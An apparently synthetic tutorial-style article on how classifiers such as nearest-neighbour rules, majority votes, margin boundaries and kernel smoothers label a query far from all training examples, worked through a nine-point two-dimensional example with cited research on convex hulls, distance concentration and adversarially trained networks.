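# How learners classify points far from all their training data when groups of examples disagree

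## A new point far from every labelled example

Classification is the task of assigning a category, or label, to an input, based on other inputs whose labels are known. These labelled inputs are the training examples. A learner is a procedure that uses them to produce a classifier, which is a rule for labelling new inputs. Most new inputs resemble the training examples. An input is hard to classify when it lies far from all of them and different groups of examples suggest different labels. Classifiers usually assign a label even then. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) points out that a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat.

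An input described by d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the input space. In Freeborn's (2026) *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, for example, a picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high becomes a point with 784 coordinates. A classifier is a function from points to labels, and its decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. Distance here means straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The query point is the new, unlabelled input that the learner must classify.

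To classify a new point, a learner needs some preference among rules as well as examples. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell named this preference "bias" in 1980, and Gordon and DesJardins quote his definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Mitchell also argued, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts, that consistency alone can never select one generalization, and that a rule that only restates the examples predicts nothing beyond them. This preference is now usually called inductive bias, and it has nothing to do with prejudice. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a method that consults only the closest training examples, where the bias is the assumption that nearby points have similar answers.

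### Nine examples and one query

An example with two coordinates is enough to make the preferences conflict. Group A has six examples, at (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, −1), (2, −1), (1, −2) and (2, −2), which form a tight block just right of the vertical axis. Group B has three examples, spaced along a vertical line left of the axis, at (−1, 0), (−1, 5) and (−1, 10). The query point, q = (5, 20), is well above and to the right of all the examples.

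| Principle | Calculation | Label for q |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | Closest B example 11.7 away, closest A example 20.2 away | B |
| Group balance, as a majority vote | Six A, three B | A |
| Region membership, as the side of a boundary | Boundary x = 0; q has x = 5 | A |
| Region membership, as the extent of a category | q is outside the smallest upright rectangle around either group | Neither |

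The nearest-neighbour rule gives the query the label of the closest training example. For q, that example is (−1, 10), at a distance of √(6² + 10²) ≈ 11.7, so q gets the label B.

Group balance is the relative number of examples in each group, and therefore how much each group counts toward the predicted label. The crudest rule based on it is the majority vote, which gives every query the most common label in the training set, regardless of its position. This rule works poorly near the data, where it mislabels all three examples of B. It is easier to defend far from the data, because the query's position may carry little information there.

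Region membership gives the query the label of the part of input space that contains it. "Region" has two senses here, which give very different results at q. In the first, a region is everything on one side of a decision boundary. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) describes how a trained image classifier divides its entire domain this way and assigns a class to each part. For the nine examples, a natural choice of boundary is the straight line with the widest margin, where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest training example. That line is x = 0, with a margin of 1. No separating line can have a wider margin, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are only 2 apart. The line extends forever in both directions, so it assigns q to A even though the nearest example of A is more than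 20 units away.

In the other sense, a region is the range of inputs that could plausibly belong to a bounded category such as A or B. A's examples span a rectangle 1 wide and 2 high, B's span a vertical segment 10 long, and neither shape contains q. Someone could draw larger outlines, but the examples don't determine how much larger, so that choice is an assumption about the categories. A boundary like x = 0 labels every point that isn't on the line, whereas with bounded categories a point can fall in neither region or, if they overlap, in both.

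The majority and the boundary both give A at q, but their agreement is a coincidence. Without the four lower examples of A, B has the majority by three to two, but the widest-margin line stays at x = 0. If the two upper examples of B are removed instead, the nearest example to q becomes one of A's, and the line again doesn't change. Each principle depends on a different feature of the data. One rule that fits all nine examples gives A at q and another gives B, so fitting the examples doesn't determine the answer at q.

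### What counts as far

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training inputs. This difference can be measured in more than one way, and the same point can be OOD by one common measure but not by another.

One definition of extrapolation is prediction outside the convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Prediction inside the hull is then interpolation. In the plane, a rubber band stretched around the examples would trace the hull's outline. In any number of dimensions, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the examples, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The other definition compares the query's distance from the examples with the examples' distances from one another.

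The point q is far from the examples by both measures. It lies outside the hull, and the closest point of the hull is the example (−1, 10), 11.7 away. For comparison, the nine examples are 4.6 apart on average, and the two most distant are 12.4 apart. The two measures can give different results for other points. For example, (−0.5, 7.5) is inside the hull but 2.5 from the nearest example, while (2.1, −1) is outside the hull but only 0.1 from an example. *Everything all at once* (2025), which deals with mixtures of pesticides, warns that in practice parts of the hull may have little or no support in the observed data.

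### The convex hull in many dimensions

As the number of coordinates grows, the hull soon stops separating familiar points from strange ones, because almost every point falls outside it. Suppose nine examples have coordinates that are independent random draws, and a tenth comes from the same source. On any one coordinate, the tenth falls between the smallest and largest of the other nine with probability 8/10. A point inside the hull must do this on every coordinate, so with d coordinates the tenth example's chance of being inside is at most 0.8 to the power d. That limit is 64% with two coordinates, 11% with ten, and about two in ten billion with a hundred.

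More examples help, but the number needed quickly becomes impractical as the dimension d grows. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) reports the known thresholds for points drawn uniformly from a solid body. The hull fills most of a cube only when the sample reaches roughly 2.14 to the power d, and most of a ball only when it reaches roughly d to the power d/2. In 100 dimensions, that is about 10³³ examples for the cube and 10¹⁰⁰ for the ball.

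*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) noted that high-dimensional generalization requires extrapolation even if the test data come from the same source as the training data. A year later, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) claimed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull of any realistic dataset. Models in everyday use must therefore be extrapolating, and since many of them perform very well, extrapolation in this sense cannot be a sign of failure. The theorem at the start of their paper sets the threshold for a ball far too low, at 2^(d/2)/d examples, because it uses the formula for a different problem, whether every point in a sample lies outside the hull of the rest. The higher, correct threshold strengthens their case.

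Their experiments do not depend on the theorem. They passed test images through ResNet18, a network that represents each image as 512 numbers, and kept a random selection of those numbers. When they kept 10 numbers, 90% to 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, depending on the dataset. The share was 21% to 52% with 20 numbers and at most 14% with 30.

Hull membership can be rare even when data lie on or near a curved surface of few dimensions, as natural data do according to the manifold hypothesis. Balestriero and colleagues generated data along a single curve that bends through many dimensions, and hull membership was just as rare as for data that fill the space. It depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, and a curve with enough bends needs one with many dimensions.

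Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometry but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. A point halfway along an arc between two examples is outside their hull because it is not on the straight line joining them, but it is still between them when measured along the arc. To find such curved coordinates, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small classifiers on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, reduced the 128 values in each classifier's last hidden layer to eight, and sometimes four, without losing the classifier's accuracy. In those coordinates, nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training images.

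Yousefzadeh had earlier found that every CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the hull in the 64-dimensional last layer of a trained network, and took this as evidence that no such low-dimensional surface exists. That does not follow, because the test used the layer's 64 coordinates, in which a curved surface can have a very large hull. Freeborn concludes that both accounts are probably right, with most predictions by deep networks lying outside the hull and close to interpolation on the manifold.

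Both sides of the dispute over the word "interpolation" think that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy. Bonnasse-Gahot tested this by compressing images to 16 numbers each, which put about half the test images inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors well, and knowing whether an image was inside the hull added little reliable information. The networks were small, and some distance measures did not fit this pattern for one weak type of network on CIFAR-10, so the finding may not apply to every model. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found further evidence that being on the hull does not ensure accuracy. When they replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the closest point on the hull, accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%, because the replacements were vague blends of training images that people would also struggle to recognise.

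Comparing q's distance from the hull with the spacing of the training examples gives a better idea of what sets q apart. Yousefzadeh found that the farthest CIFAR-10 test image is about 3,500 units of pixel distance from the hull. Two training images are on average 4,838 units apart, and the hull's diameter is 13,621, so that test image is outside the hull by about 0.7 of the average gap and roughly a quarter of the diameter. For q, the distance is 2.5 times the average gap and 94% of the diameter. Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set, such as a new photograph of a car, from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as a liver scan shown to the same classifier. On these numbers, q looks more like the liver scan. The comparison is rough because pixel distance is a crude measure of similarity, and a new background can move a photograph of a cat a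 long way even though it still shows a cat.

### What the learner answers, what is right and what is prudent

"Which label should q have?" combines three questions that need different evidence. One is which label a given learner will assign to q. That depends on the learner's algorithm and training data, so we can work it out, as in the table, or train the learner and check its output.

The right answer depends on what produced the labels. Suppose the two coordinates are measurements of a mushroom, with A for edible and B for poisonous. The mushroom's chemistry determines the correct label, and the distance to (−1, 10) and the count of six to three matter only if something connects them to that chemistry. Mathematical work on extrapolation has to state that connection as an assumption. *Into the danger zone* (2026), which studies the prediction of numerical quantities instead of labels, examines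 what properties of the target function make stable extrapolation possible and how far it can reach. The answers depend on how smooth the function is. Flexible models such as neural networks build in almost no assumptions about how the data arose, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) gives this as the reason their predictions often deteriorate quickly where training data are sparse.

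The prudent choice also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If eating a poisonous mushroom is a hundred times as bad as throwing away an edible one, eating is worth the risk only when the chance of poison is below about 1%. So a forager who is fairly confident that q is an A could still be right to leave it alone or ask someone who knows mushrooms.

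## Copying the label of the nearest example

The nearest-neighbour rule labels q as B because of one example, (−1, 10). That example also determines the label of almost half of all very distant points. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea behind the rule to Alhazen's *Book of Optics*, from the early 11th century. Mathematical study began with two unpublished reports by Fix and Hodges in 1951 and 1952. Since the rule needs no training beyond storing the examples, we can work out its answer exactly at any distance.

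### Voronoi cells and distant queries

Each example has a Voronoi cell, which is the set of points at least as close to it as to any other example. In two dimensions, the points equally far from two examples form a straight line, halfway between them and at right angles to the segment that joins them. In higher dimensions, they form a flat surface. Every cell is therefore a convex shape with straight or flat sides. The rule gives every point in a cell the label of that cell's example, and its decision boundary consists of the sides where cells with different labels meet.

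Some cells are finite and others extend forever. To find out which, imagine a query moving away from the origin in a fixed direction. Let u be an arrow of length 1 in that direction, so that the query is at tu after travelling a distance t. Its squared distance from an example xᵢ is

|tu − xᵢ|² = t² − 2t(u · xᵢ) + |xᵢ|²

Here u · xᵢ is the dot product, which measures how far xᵢ lies from the origin in the direction of u. The term t² is the same for every example, so it can't affect which one is closest. The last term doesn't grow with t, so once t is large, the middle term determines which example is nearest. That is the example with the largest dot product, so the query gets the label of the example farthest out in the direction of travel. Starting from a point other than the origin changes how soon that example becomes nearest, but not which example it is, unless two tie.

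The direction from the origin to q is u = (1, 4)/√17. Its dot product with (−1, 10) is 9.5, with (−1, 5) is 4.6, and with (2, 0) is only 0.5, the highest value among A's examples. If a query moves from the origin toward q, its label is A at first, because (1, 0) is the nearest example. At 2.9 units, (−1, 5) becomes the nearest and the label changes to B. At 7.7 units, (−1, 10) becomes the nearest, and it remains so at q, 20.6 units from the origin, and at all greater distances, so the label stays B.

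Only examples on the edge of the convex hull have unbounded cells, because only they can be farthest out in some direction. The hull of the nine examples has five corners, and each corner's cell widens into a sector that covers a fixed share of all directions.

| Corner of the hull | Label | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 10) | B | 45.4% |
| (2, −2) | A | 25% |
| (1, −2) | A | 12.5% |
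| (−1, 0) | B | 12.5% |
| (2, 0) | A | 4.6% |

B therefore gets 58% of the distant plane with half as many examples as A. Two more examples, (−1, 5) and (2, −1), lie on sides of the hull between corners. Their cells are also unbounded, but they are strips of constant width, so they cover a share of directions that shrinks toward zero with distance. The remaining two, (1, 0) and (1, −1), are inside the hull and have no effect on distant queries. Adding a thousand more examples of A inside the hull would not change how distant queries are classified.

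A single stray example can change the label across a large share of directions. Suppose we add a tenth example with the label A at (0, 12), a little over 2 units from (−1, 10). It is now the closest example to q, at 9.4 units, so q's label changes from B to A. The new example's cell covers 40% of all directions, and A's total share rises from 42% to 80%. If someone had recorded the new example's label wrongly, the mistake would affect its whole sector.

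A common protection against a stray example is to take a majority vote among the k nearest examples. Bloch (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, calls this the K-NN classifier. With k = 3, the stray example no longer determines the label at q, because the next two nearest examples are both B's. But the choice of k also affects the label. For the original nine examples, q gets B when k is 1, 3 or 5, and A when k is 7 or 9. At k = 9 every example votes, so the rule is the same as the majority vote. Some weighted votes over all the examples instead reduce to the nearest-neighbour rule far from the data.

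### The guarantee of Cover and Hart

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published the best-known result about the nearest-neighbour rule, a limit on its error rate, in 1967. They compared this rate with the Bayes error R*, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, even one that knew the exact probability of each label at every point. With two labels, as the number of training examples grows without limit, the rule's error rate approaches a value no greater than 2R*(1 − R*), and so at most twice R*. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs of the inequality.

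The factor of two comes from comparing the rule with the best classifier at a single query. Let η be the probability that the query has the label B. The rule is wrong when the query and its neighbour have different labels. If the neighbour is so close that its own probability of being a B is also η, this happens with probability 2η(1 − η). The best classifier picks the more likely label and is wrong with probability r, the smaller of η and 1 − η. Since 2η(1 − η) equals 2r(1 − r), it is never more than 2r. Averaging over all queries gives the theorem.

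Whether a factor of two is good depends on R*, the best possible error. If R* is 25%, the limit is 37.5%, not much better than tossing a coin. If R* is 0.001%, as *Nearest Neighbor Methods in Statistics and Data Mining* (2024) points out, the rule approaches an error of no more than 0.002%, while fitting every training example perfectly because each is its own nearest neighbour.

All of this requires the neighbour to be close, and for q it isn't. The requirement enters Bloch's proof through p, the probability that one new training example falls within a distance r of the query. The chance that all N examples miss that neighbourhood is (1 − p) to the power N. If p is above zero, this chance shrinks toward zero as N grows, but sometimes slowly. For example, if p is one in a million, there is still a 37% chance that a million examples all miss. If p is zero, the chance of a miss is always 1.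 Bloch calls points with such an empty neighbourhood "lost" and proves that a query from the same source as the training data has zero probability of being lost.

The rule could therefore be wrong at every lost point, including q, and still meet Cover and Hart's bound, because lost points contribute nothing to the average error. If the process behind A and B never produces anything within 11 units of q, more examples won't bring the nearest one closer than that. Chen and Shah describe several more recent guarantees with a similar condition. These apply to data that form separate clusters, and prediction succeeds if most of a query's nearest neighbours come from its own cluster. A query that belongs to no cluster can't meet this condition.

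Some statistical methods ignore distant neighbours for this reason. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, estimates the average of some quantity over a new population by giving each member the value of its nearest labelled neighbours. When those neighbours are too far away, the method enters 0 instead because, Viel argues, distant observations provide no relevant information about a general smooth function. If we code the two labels as −1 and 1 and set the cut-off at 1 unit, q gets 0, which favours neither label. Viel can drop the cut-off when the function is bounded, as a probability is. Dropping it is reasonable for an average, where a few bad values do limited harm, but it doesn't help someone who needs the label of one particular point.

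Stronger assumptions can sometimes make up for missing data. *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift* (2024) proves that, under conditions limiting how much the training and query populations differ, a classifier's error can approach the best possible as training examples accumulate, even though some queries fall where no training example could.

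### The choice of distance

Which example is nearest depends on how we measure distance, and for distant queries that choice can easily change the label. Suppose the second coordinate is a length in millimetres and we convert it to centimetres by dividing by 10. The example (−1, 10) is then 6.1 from q and (2, 0) is only 3.6 away, so q's label changes from B to A. The label changes whenever we shrink the second coordinate to less than 0.3 of its original size. The mushrooms are the same in either unit, and the nine examples give no reason to prefer one.

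Chen and Shah think the method is popular partly because people can use a distance designed for a particular kind of data or learn one with a neural network. They also warn that a poor choice of distance can make prediction impossible.

*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) examines when data can settle the choice. In its illustration, a learner may compare points by horizontal position alone or by vertical position alone. Comparing horizontally gives q the label A, since q is at 5 and the closest examples are A's at 2. Comparing vertically gives it the label B, since q is at 20 and the closest example is the B at 10. The training examples can sometimes rule out one comparison, and here they rule out the vertical one because (−1, 0) and (1, 0) have the same height but different labels.

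If (−1, 0) were missing, both comparisons would fit the remaining eight examples perfectly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the learner can then use unlabelled queries to choose between the comparisons, if one places the queries close to training examples and the other doesn't. Otherwise, the learner needs labels for some of the queries. Their guarantee requires the distance from every query to its nearest training example to be less than half the gap between the two labels. The horizontal gap would be 2, with q 3 away from the nearest example, and the vertical gap would be 5, with q 10 away. So q would be too far from the training examples under both comparisons for the guarantee to apply.

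When points have many coordinates, the differences between their distances are small compared with the distances. A squared distance is a sum with one term for each coordinate. If the terms are independent, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, while the spread (standard deviation) of the distances hardly changes. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) shows this with 10,000 distances between random points from a standard bell-curve distribution. In 300 dimensions, most distances are around 25 and none is below 20. The spread is about 1 in both 3 and 300 dimensions, but that is 42% of the average distance in 3 dimensions and 4% in 300.

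*Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) likewise states that the gap between the distances to the nearest and farthest neighbours tends to a constant, and their ratio tends to 1. A little noise is then likely to change which example is nearest. Another measure of distance may not help, since *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) extends the result to distances that use only the largest coordinate difference or the angle between two points. A few points, known as hubs, can also become the nearest neighbours of many others without being meaningfully close to them. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) concludes that ranking by distance becomes less stable and less reliable in systems that retrieve documents by comparing long lists of numbers.

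These results assume coordinates that vary more or less independently, which real data rarely do. Under the manifold hypothesis, which *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) supports, the number of coordinates overstates the problem. But a query far enough away has the same difficulty even in the plane. As it moves out past q, its distances to (−1, 10) and (2, 0) both grow without limit, while the difference between them settles at about 9 units. At 2,000 units from the origin, the two distances differ by less than half a percent. The rule still assigns the label B because it uses only the order of the distances.

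### Do neural networks copy the nearest label?

*Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2023) measures nearest category generalization (NCG), the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs to which a neural network gives the label of their nearest training example. A network doesn't look up stored examples when it classifies an input, so it has no obvious reason to follow this nearest-neighbour rule.

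They used two kinds of OOD image: images from whole classes that they had left out of the training set, and corrupted images. A network trained without images of trucks, for example, must give a truck some other label. They measured distance between images both in pixel space, by comparing raw pixel values, and in feature space, by comparing the numbers that a network computes to represent each image.

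They also compared natural (ordinary) training with adversarial training. Adversarial training defends against adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong label. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small change that most misleads the network, then adjusts the network to resist it. The robustness radius is the largest change the algorithm considers.

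On CIFAR-10 in pixel space, NCG was 0.24 for naturally trained networks and 0.34 to 0.37 for adversarially trained ones. With one of the ten classes left out, random guessing among the other nine would give 0.11. In feature space, NCG was 0.82 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues also tested 255 sets of corrupted images, and NCG was above chance on every one. Adversarially trained networks had higher NCG across many datasets, and Yang and colleagues concluded that robust networks resemble a nearest-neighbour classifier on OOD data.

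The resemblance in pixel space is limited, because even the robust networks disagreed with the nearest neighbour on almost two thirds of the images. The high agreement in feature space is less surprising than it looks, because a network trained to classify images tends to give similar features to images with the same label. A classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule that both use those features therefore rely on much the same information.

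The difference between the two kinds of training must come from changes that adversarial training makes to the network's decisions well outside the region it directly constrains. A robust network gives the same label to everything within the robustness radius of a training image, so it would automatically copy that label to any OOD image within the radius. But the OOD images in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* were much farther away. For a sense of scale, a common limit in adversarial training is a change of 8/255 of the full range to each pixel value, which for a CIFAR-10 image amounts to a straight-line distance of at most 1.74. On the same scale, Yousefzadeh's average distance between two CIFAR-10 training images is about 19.

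In one figure by Yang and colleagues, one group of examples lies between two groups with another label. This layout helps to show how a constraint near the examples can affect the boundary far from them. Suppose red examples fill a vertical segment at x = 0, from y = −2 to y = 2, and blue examples fill matching segments at x = −4 and x = 4. The nearest-neighbour boundary between red and the right-hand blue group is the vertical line x = 2. A straight boundary that only has to separate these two groups can lean by up to 45 degrees, so at height 20 it could be anywhere from x = −18 to x = 22. If it must also stay at least 1.5 units from every example, it can lean by only 13 degrees. At height 20 it must then lie between x = −2.6 and x = 6.6, much closer to the nearest-neighbour boundary.

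A curved boundary could instead close over the red segment 1.5 units above its top and label everything higher as blue, which would satisfy the same constraint. How far the effect reaches therefore depends on how a network continues its boundary beyond the data, and many networks continue it in nearly straight pieces.

Yang and colleagues also tried to build the nearest-neighbour pattern into networks more directly, by training them to keep one label across part of each example's Voronoi cell, called a sub-Voronoi region. These regions can be larger where examples are sparse, whereas a single robustness radius for all examples is limited by the most crowded ones. In the nine-example case, (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are 2 units apart, so a shared radius can't be more than 1 without a conflict between labels, even though the isolated example (−1, 10) could have a radius of 5. Training with sub-Voronoi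 regions lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images.

### Agreement and accuracy

The nearest label is often wrong. For images from a held-out class, it is always wrong, because the correct label isn't among the options. In that experiment, NCG measures only how a network generalises, not whether it generalises well. The agreement also weakens with distance on colour images, so the results give less support to predictions about points as remote as q.

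No later study appears to have repeated the NCG measurements under that name, but Hagai and Weiss (2024) made a closely related comparison near the data in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*. They turned CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as dog against frog, and compared the nearest-neighbour rule in pixel space with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. On unaltered test images, the nearest-neighbour rule was right 75% of the time, compared with 93% for TRADES with settings chosen for each problem. A network that copied the nearest label perfectly would therefore be a much worse classifier than one trained with TRADES.

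Results were more mixed for small changes to the images. Hagai and Weiss counted a classifier as right on an image only if no permitted change could make it wrong. When they limited the change to each pixel, as in training, TRADES was right on 73% of test images and the nearest-neighbour rule on 59%. When they instead limited the total straight-line distance to 1.74, TRADES was right on 28% and the nearest-neighbour rule on 53%. The rule also beat almost all of 69 publicly available robust networks on this second test. So adversarially trained networks behave quite unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier even close to the training images, although the training makes them more like one farther away.

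Internal representations may offer a closer match. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) found that adversarially trained networks arrange their class representations in an evenly spaced pattern, which persists under small adversarial changes to the images. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier built from these representations was also robust. In naturally trained networks, the same kind of change made an image's representation jump to the neighbourhood of a different class.

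Hagai and Weiss also proved that the nearest-neighbour rule is stable wherever the nearest example of one label is clearly closer than the nearest example of the other. If the difference between those two distances is δ, moving the point by less than δ/2 cannot change its label. At q, δ is 8.6, so moving q by less than 4.3 units cannot change its label from B. The nearest point with the label A is actually about 13 units away. This stability depends only on the positions of the examples and would be the same if B were the wrong label.

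### Labelling a point without recognising it as OOD

Instead of copying a label, a learner can try to detect that a query is out-of-distribution (OOD) and treat it separately. Yang and colleagues proved that, for some distributions, detecting OOD points takes far more training examples than giving them the label of their nearest category.

Suppose there are two squares, each 1 unit wide, with a gap of 2 units between them. Examples in the left square are labeled A, and examples in the right square are labeled B. Each square consists of 10,000 small tiles, and examples occur only in a random half of the tiles. A query in one of the unused tiles is OOD because no training example could appear there.

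Copying the nearest label works if the learner has at least one example from each square. Any two points in the same square are at most 1.41 apart, and points in different squares are at least 2 apart, so the nearest example always comes from the query's own square. Ten random examples include at least one from each square 99.8% of the time. But to detect that the query is OOD, a learner has to learn which tiles are in use. After 1,000 examples, about 90% of the usable tiles are still empty and look just like the unused ones. With ten coordinates and equally fine divisions, each square becomes a ten-dimensional cube with 10²⁰ tiles. Ten examples are still enough for labelling if the gap between the cubes is wide enough.

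By contrast, a learner can easily tell that q is unusual, because it is so far from all the examples. But q is hard to label, because it isn't inside either group and the answer depends on the unit of measurement.

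## Weighted votes over all the examples

At q, the nearest-neighbour rule ignores eight of the nine examples, and the majority vote ignores the position of q. A kernel smoother is a compromise: every example votes for its own label, and closer examples have more weight. The kernel k(x, xᵢ) is the function that gives the weight of the example xᵢ when the query is at x. If we code A as +1 and B as −1, the output is the weighted average of the labels yᵢ:

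f(x) = Σ k(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ k(x, xᵢ)

The output always lies between −1 and +1. The query gets the label A if the output is positive and B if it is negative. According to *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025), Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson introduced the method independently in 1964. Donald Shepard arrived at a version of it four years later while reconstructing smooth surfaces from scattered points.

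### How fast the weights fall

As a query moves away from the data, the weights of all the examples usually shrink, so the label depends on the ratios between these weights. When the query is a long way t from the origin in the direction u, its distance from xᵢ is close to t − u · xᵢ. The difference between the distances to any two examples therefore approaches a constant, as with (−1, 10) and (2, 0) earlier, and the ratio of the distances tends to 1. The difference between the squared distances usually grows without limit.

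Power-law weights have the form 1/d^β, where d is the distance and β is a fixed exponent. The weights of two examples at distances d₁ and d₂ have the ratio (d₂/d₁)^β, which tends to 1 as the point moves away from the data. The votes therefore become equal and the majority wins, whatever the exponent. For the nine examples, the output tends to (6 − 3)/9 = 1/3, so the label is A. In *AI without networks*, Mitra and Sire (2021) prove a matching result when β equals the number of coordinates, showing that the estimate far outside the data tends to the average value over the data distribution.

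Exponential weights have the form exp(−d/h), where d is the distance to an example and the bandwidth h sets how quickly influence fades. The relative weight of two examples depends on the difference between their distances, so it approaches a constant other than 1 as the point moves away in a fixed direction u. Far away, each example xᵢ has a weight proportional to exp(u · xᵢ/h), so the label depends on the direction and the bandwidth, and going farther out no longer changes it.

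Gaussian weights have the form exp(−d²/2h²), so the relative weight of two examples depends on the difference between their squared distances from the point being classified. As that point moves farther out along the ray through q, the nearest example's advantage grows without limit, until only its vote matters. The smoother therefore gives distant points on the ray the same label as the nearest-neighbour rule, which is B.

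The total weights at q show how much the choice of kernel matters before these limits take over.

| Weight | Total for A at q | Total for B at q | Label at q | Label far along the same ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/d | 0.282 | 0.196 | A | A |
| 1/d² | 0.01329 | 0.01348 | B | A |
| 1/d⁴ | 0.000030 | 0.000074 | B | A |
| Exponential, h = 10 | 0.716 | 0.634 | A | A |
| Exponential, h = 4 | 0.030 | 0.077 | B | B |
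| Gaussian, h = 20 | 3.40 | 2.15 | A | B |

Moving out along the same ray can change the label from B to A under one kernel and from A to B under another. With weights 1/d⁴, q gets B because (−1, 10) is much closer to it than any example of A. At (50, 200), ten times as far out, the ratios between the distances are close to 1, and A has the larger total weight, 3.28 billionths to 1.82 billionths. With Gaussian weights and a bandwidth of 20, q gets A because the kernel is so wide that A's larger number of examples decides the label. At (50, 200), the label is B, whose total weight is 27 times A's.

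For exponential weights, we can compare the limiting votes exp(u · xᵢ/h) directly. Along the ray through q, a bandwidth of 10 gives A 5.67 and B 5.14, and a bandwidth of 4 gives A 5.26 and B 14.75. The label changes at a bandwidth of about 8.7. The result also depends on the query's direction. If the query moves straight left, the three examples of B are the nearest. A still wins by 4.16 to 3.85 with a bandwidth of 4, because its six votes are each only slightly weaker than B's three, but B wins with a bandwidth of 2.

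The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the distance at which a power-law smoother switches to the majority. At a distance t, an exponent of β has about the same effect as an exponential kernel with bandwidth t/β, so along this ray the switch should come about 8.7β units from the origin. For β = 4 this estimate is 35 units, and the exact figure is about 39. For β = 100 it is nearly 900 units, so a query hundreds of units from the origin can still be too close for the majority to prevail.

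A smoother divides by the total weight, so you can't tell from its output that all the weights are tiny. With Gaussian weights, the output along the ray through q tends to −1, the same value as at an example of B, so the classifier looks most certain where it has the least evidence. Software may also fail at large distances. With a bandwidth of 1, standard double-precision arithmetic rounds every weight to zero once the query is about 39 units from all the examples, and the formula becomes 0/0.

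One method in Belkin, Hsu and Mitra's *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) divides the convex hull of the examples into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolates between the corners. It avoids the question of how to classify points outside the hull by setting the output for all of them halfway between the two labels.

### Which exponent is best near the data

One possible way to choose a smoother's exponent is by how the smoother behaves near the data. Barzilai and colleagues studied this behaviour for power-law weights when a fixed share of the training labels is wrong. They measured how often the smoother predicts the true label of a new point from the same source as the number of examples grows without limit.

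The answer depends on how β compares with the number of coordinates d. If β equals d, the error tends to zero, as Luc Devroye and two colleagues proved in 1998. If β is greater than d, the smoother behaves much like a vote among a few nearest neighbours. A mislabelled example then causes errors only near it, so the overall error is small when wrong labels are rare. If β is less than d, distant examples keep too much influence, and for some datasets the error stays above a fixed level even when almost every training label is right.

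In one of their experiments, they placed 2,000 examples on a line, with about a tenth of them in one interval and the rest in another, and gave the two intervals different true labels. As they lowered the exponent below 1, the smoother soon gave the larger group's label to the whole smaller group, so the error reached 10% whatever the share of wrong labels.

The nine examples show the same effect. The point (−1, 2.5) lies exactly halfway between two examples of B, but with weights 1/d, A has a total weight of 1.42 there and B has 0.93. So the kernel that chooses the majority class, A, at q also chooses it among B's own examples.

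In a plane, the best exponent by this standard is 2, which puts B ahead at q by only 1.4%. The theorem gives no reason to prefer B at q, because it covers only queries from the same source as the training data. Barzilai and colleagues also found that the relevant number of dimensions can be smaller than the number of coordinates. When they placed data on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, the best exponent was 2. They suggest overestimating the dimension if it is unknown, since an exponent that is too high does less harm than one that is too low.

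Even with the best exponent, the smoother learns slowly. Mitra and Sire estimate how many examples effectively contribute to a prediction by scaling the weights to add up to 1, then dividing 1 by the sum of their squares. Within the data, this number typically grows only as the natural logarithm of the sample size, so a million examples contribute about as much as 14 equally weighted ones. Outside the data, the smoother averages over a much larger share of the examples. At q, with weights 1/d², the effective number is 6.9 out of nine, and it approaches nine farther out.

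### Kernel machines and the size of a group

A kernel machine also adds up contributions from all the examples, but it doesn't give each one a vote for its own label. Its output is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The basic version chooses the coefficients αᵢ so that the output at each training example equals that example's label. This requires solving a system of equations, one per example. Belkin and colleagues call such methods inverse and contrast them with direct methods, such as smoothers, which need no fitting.

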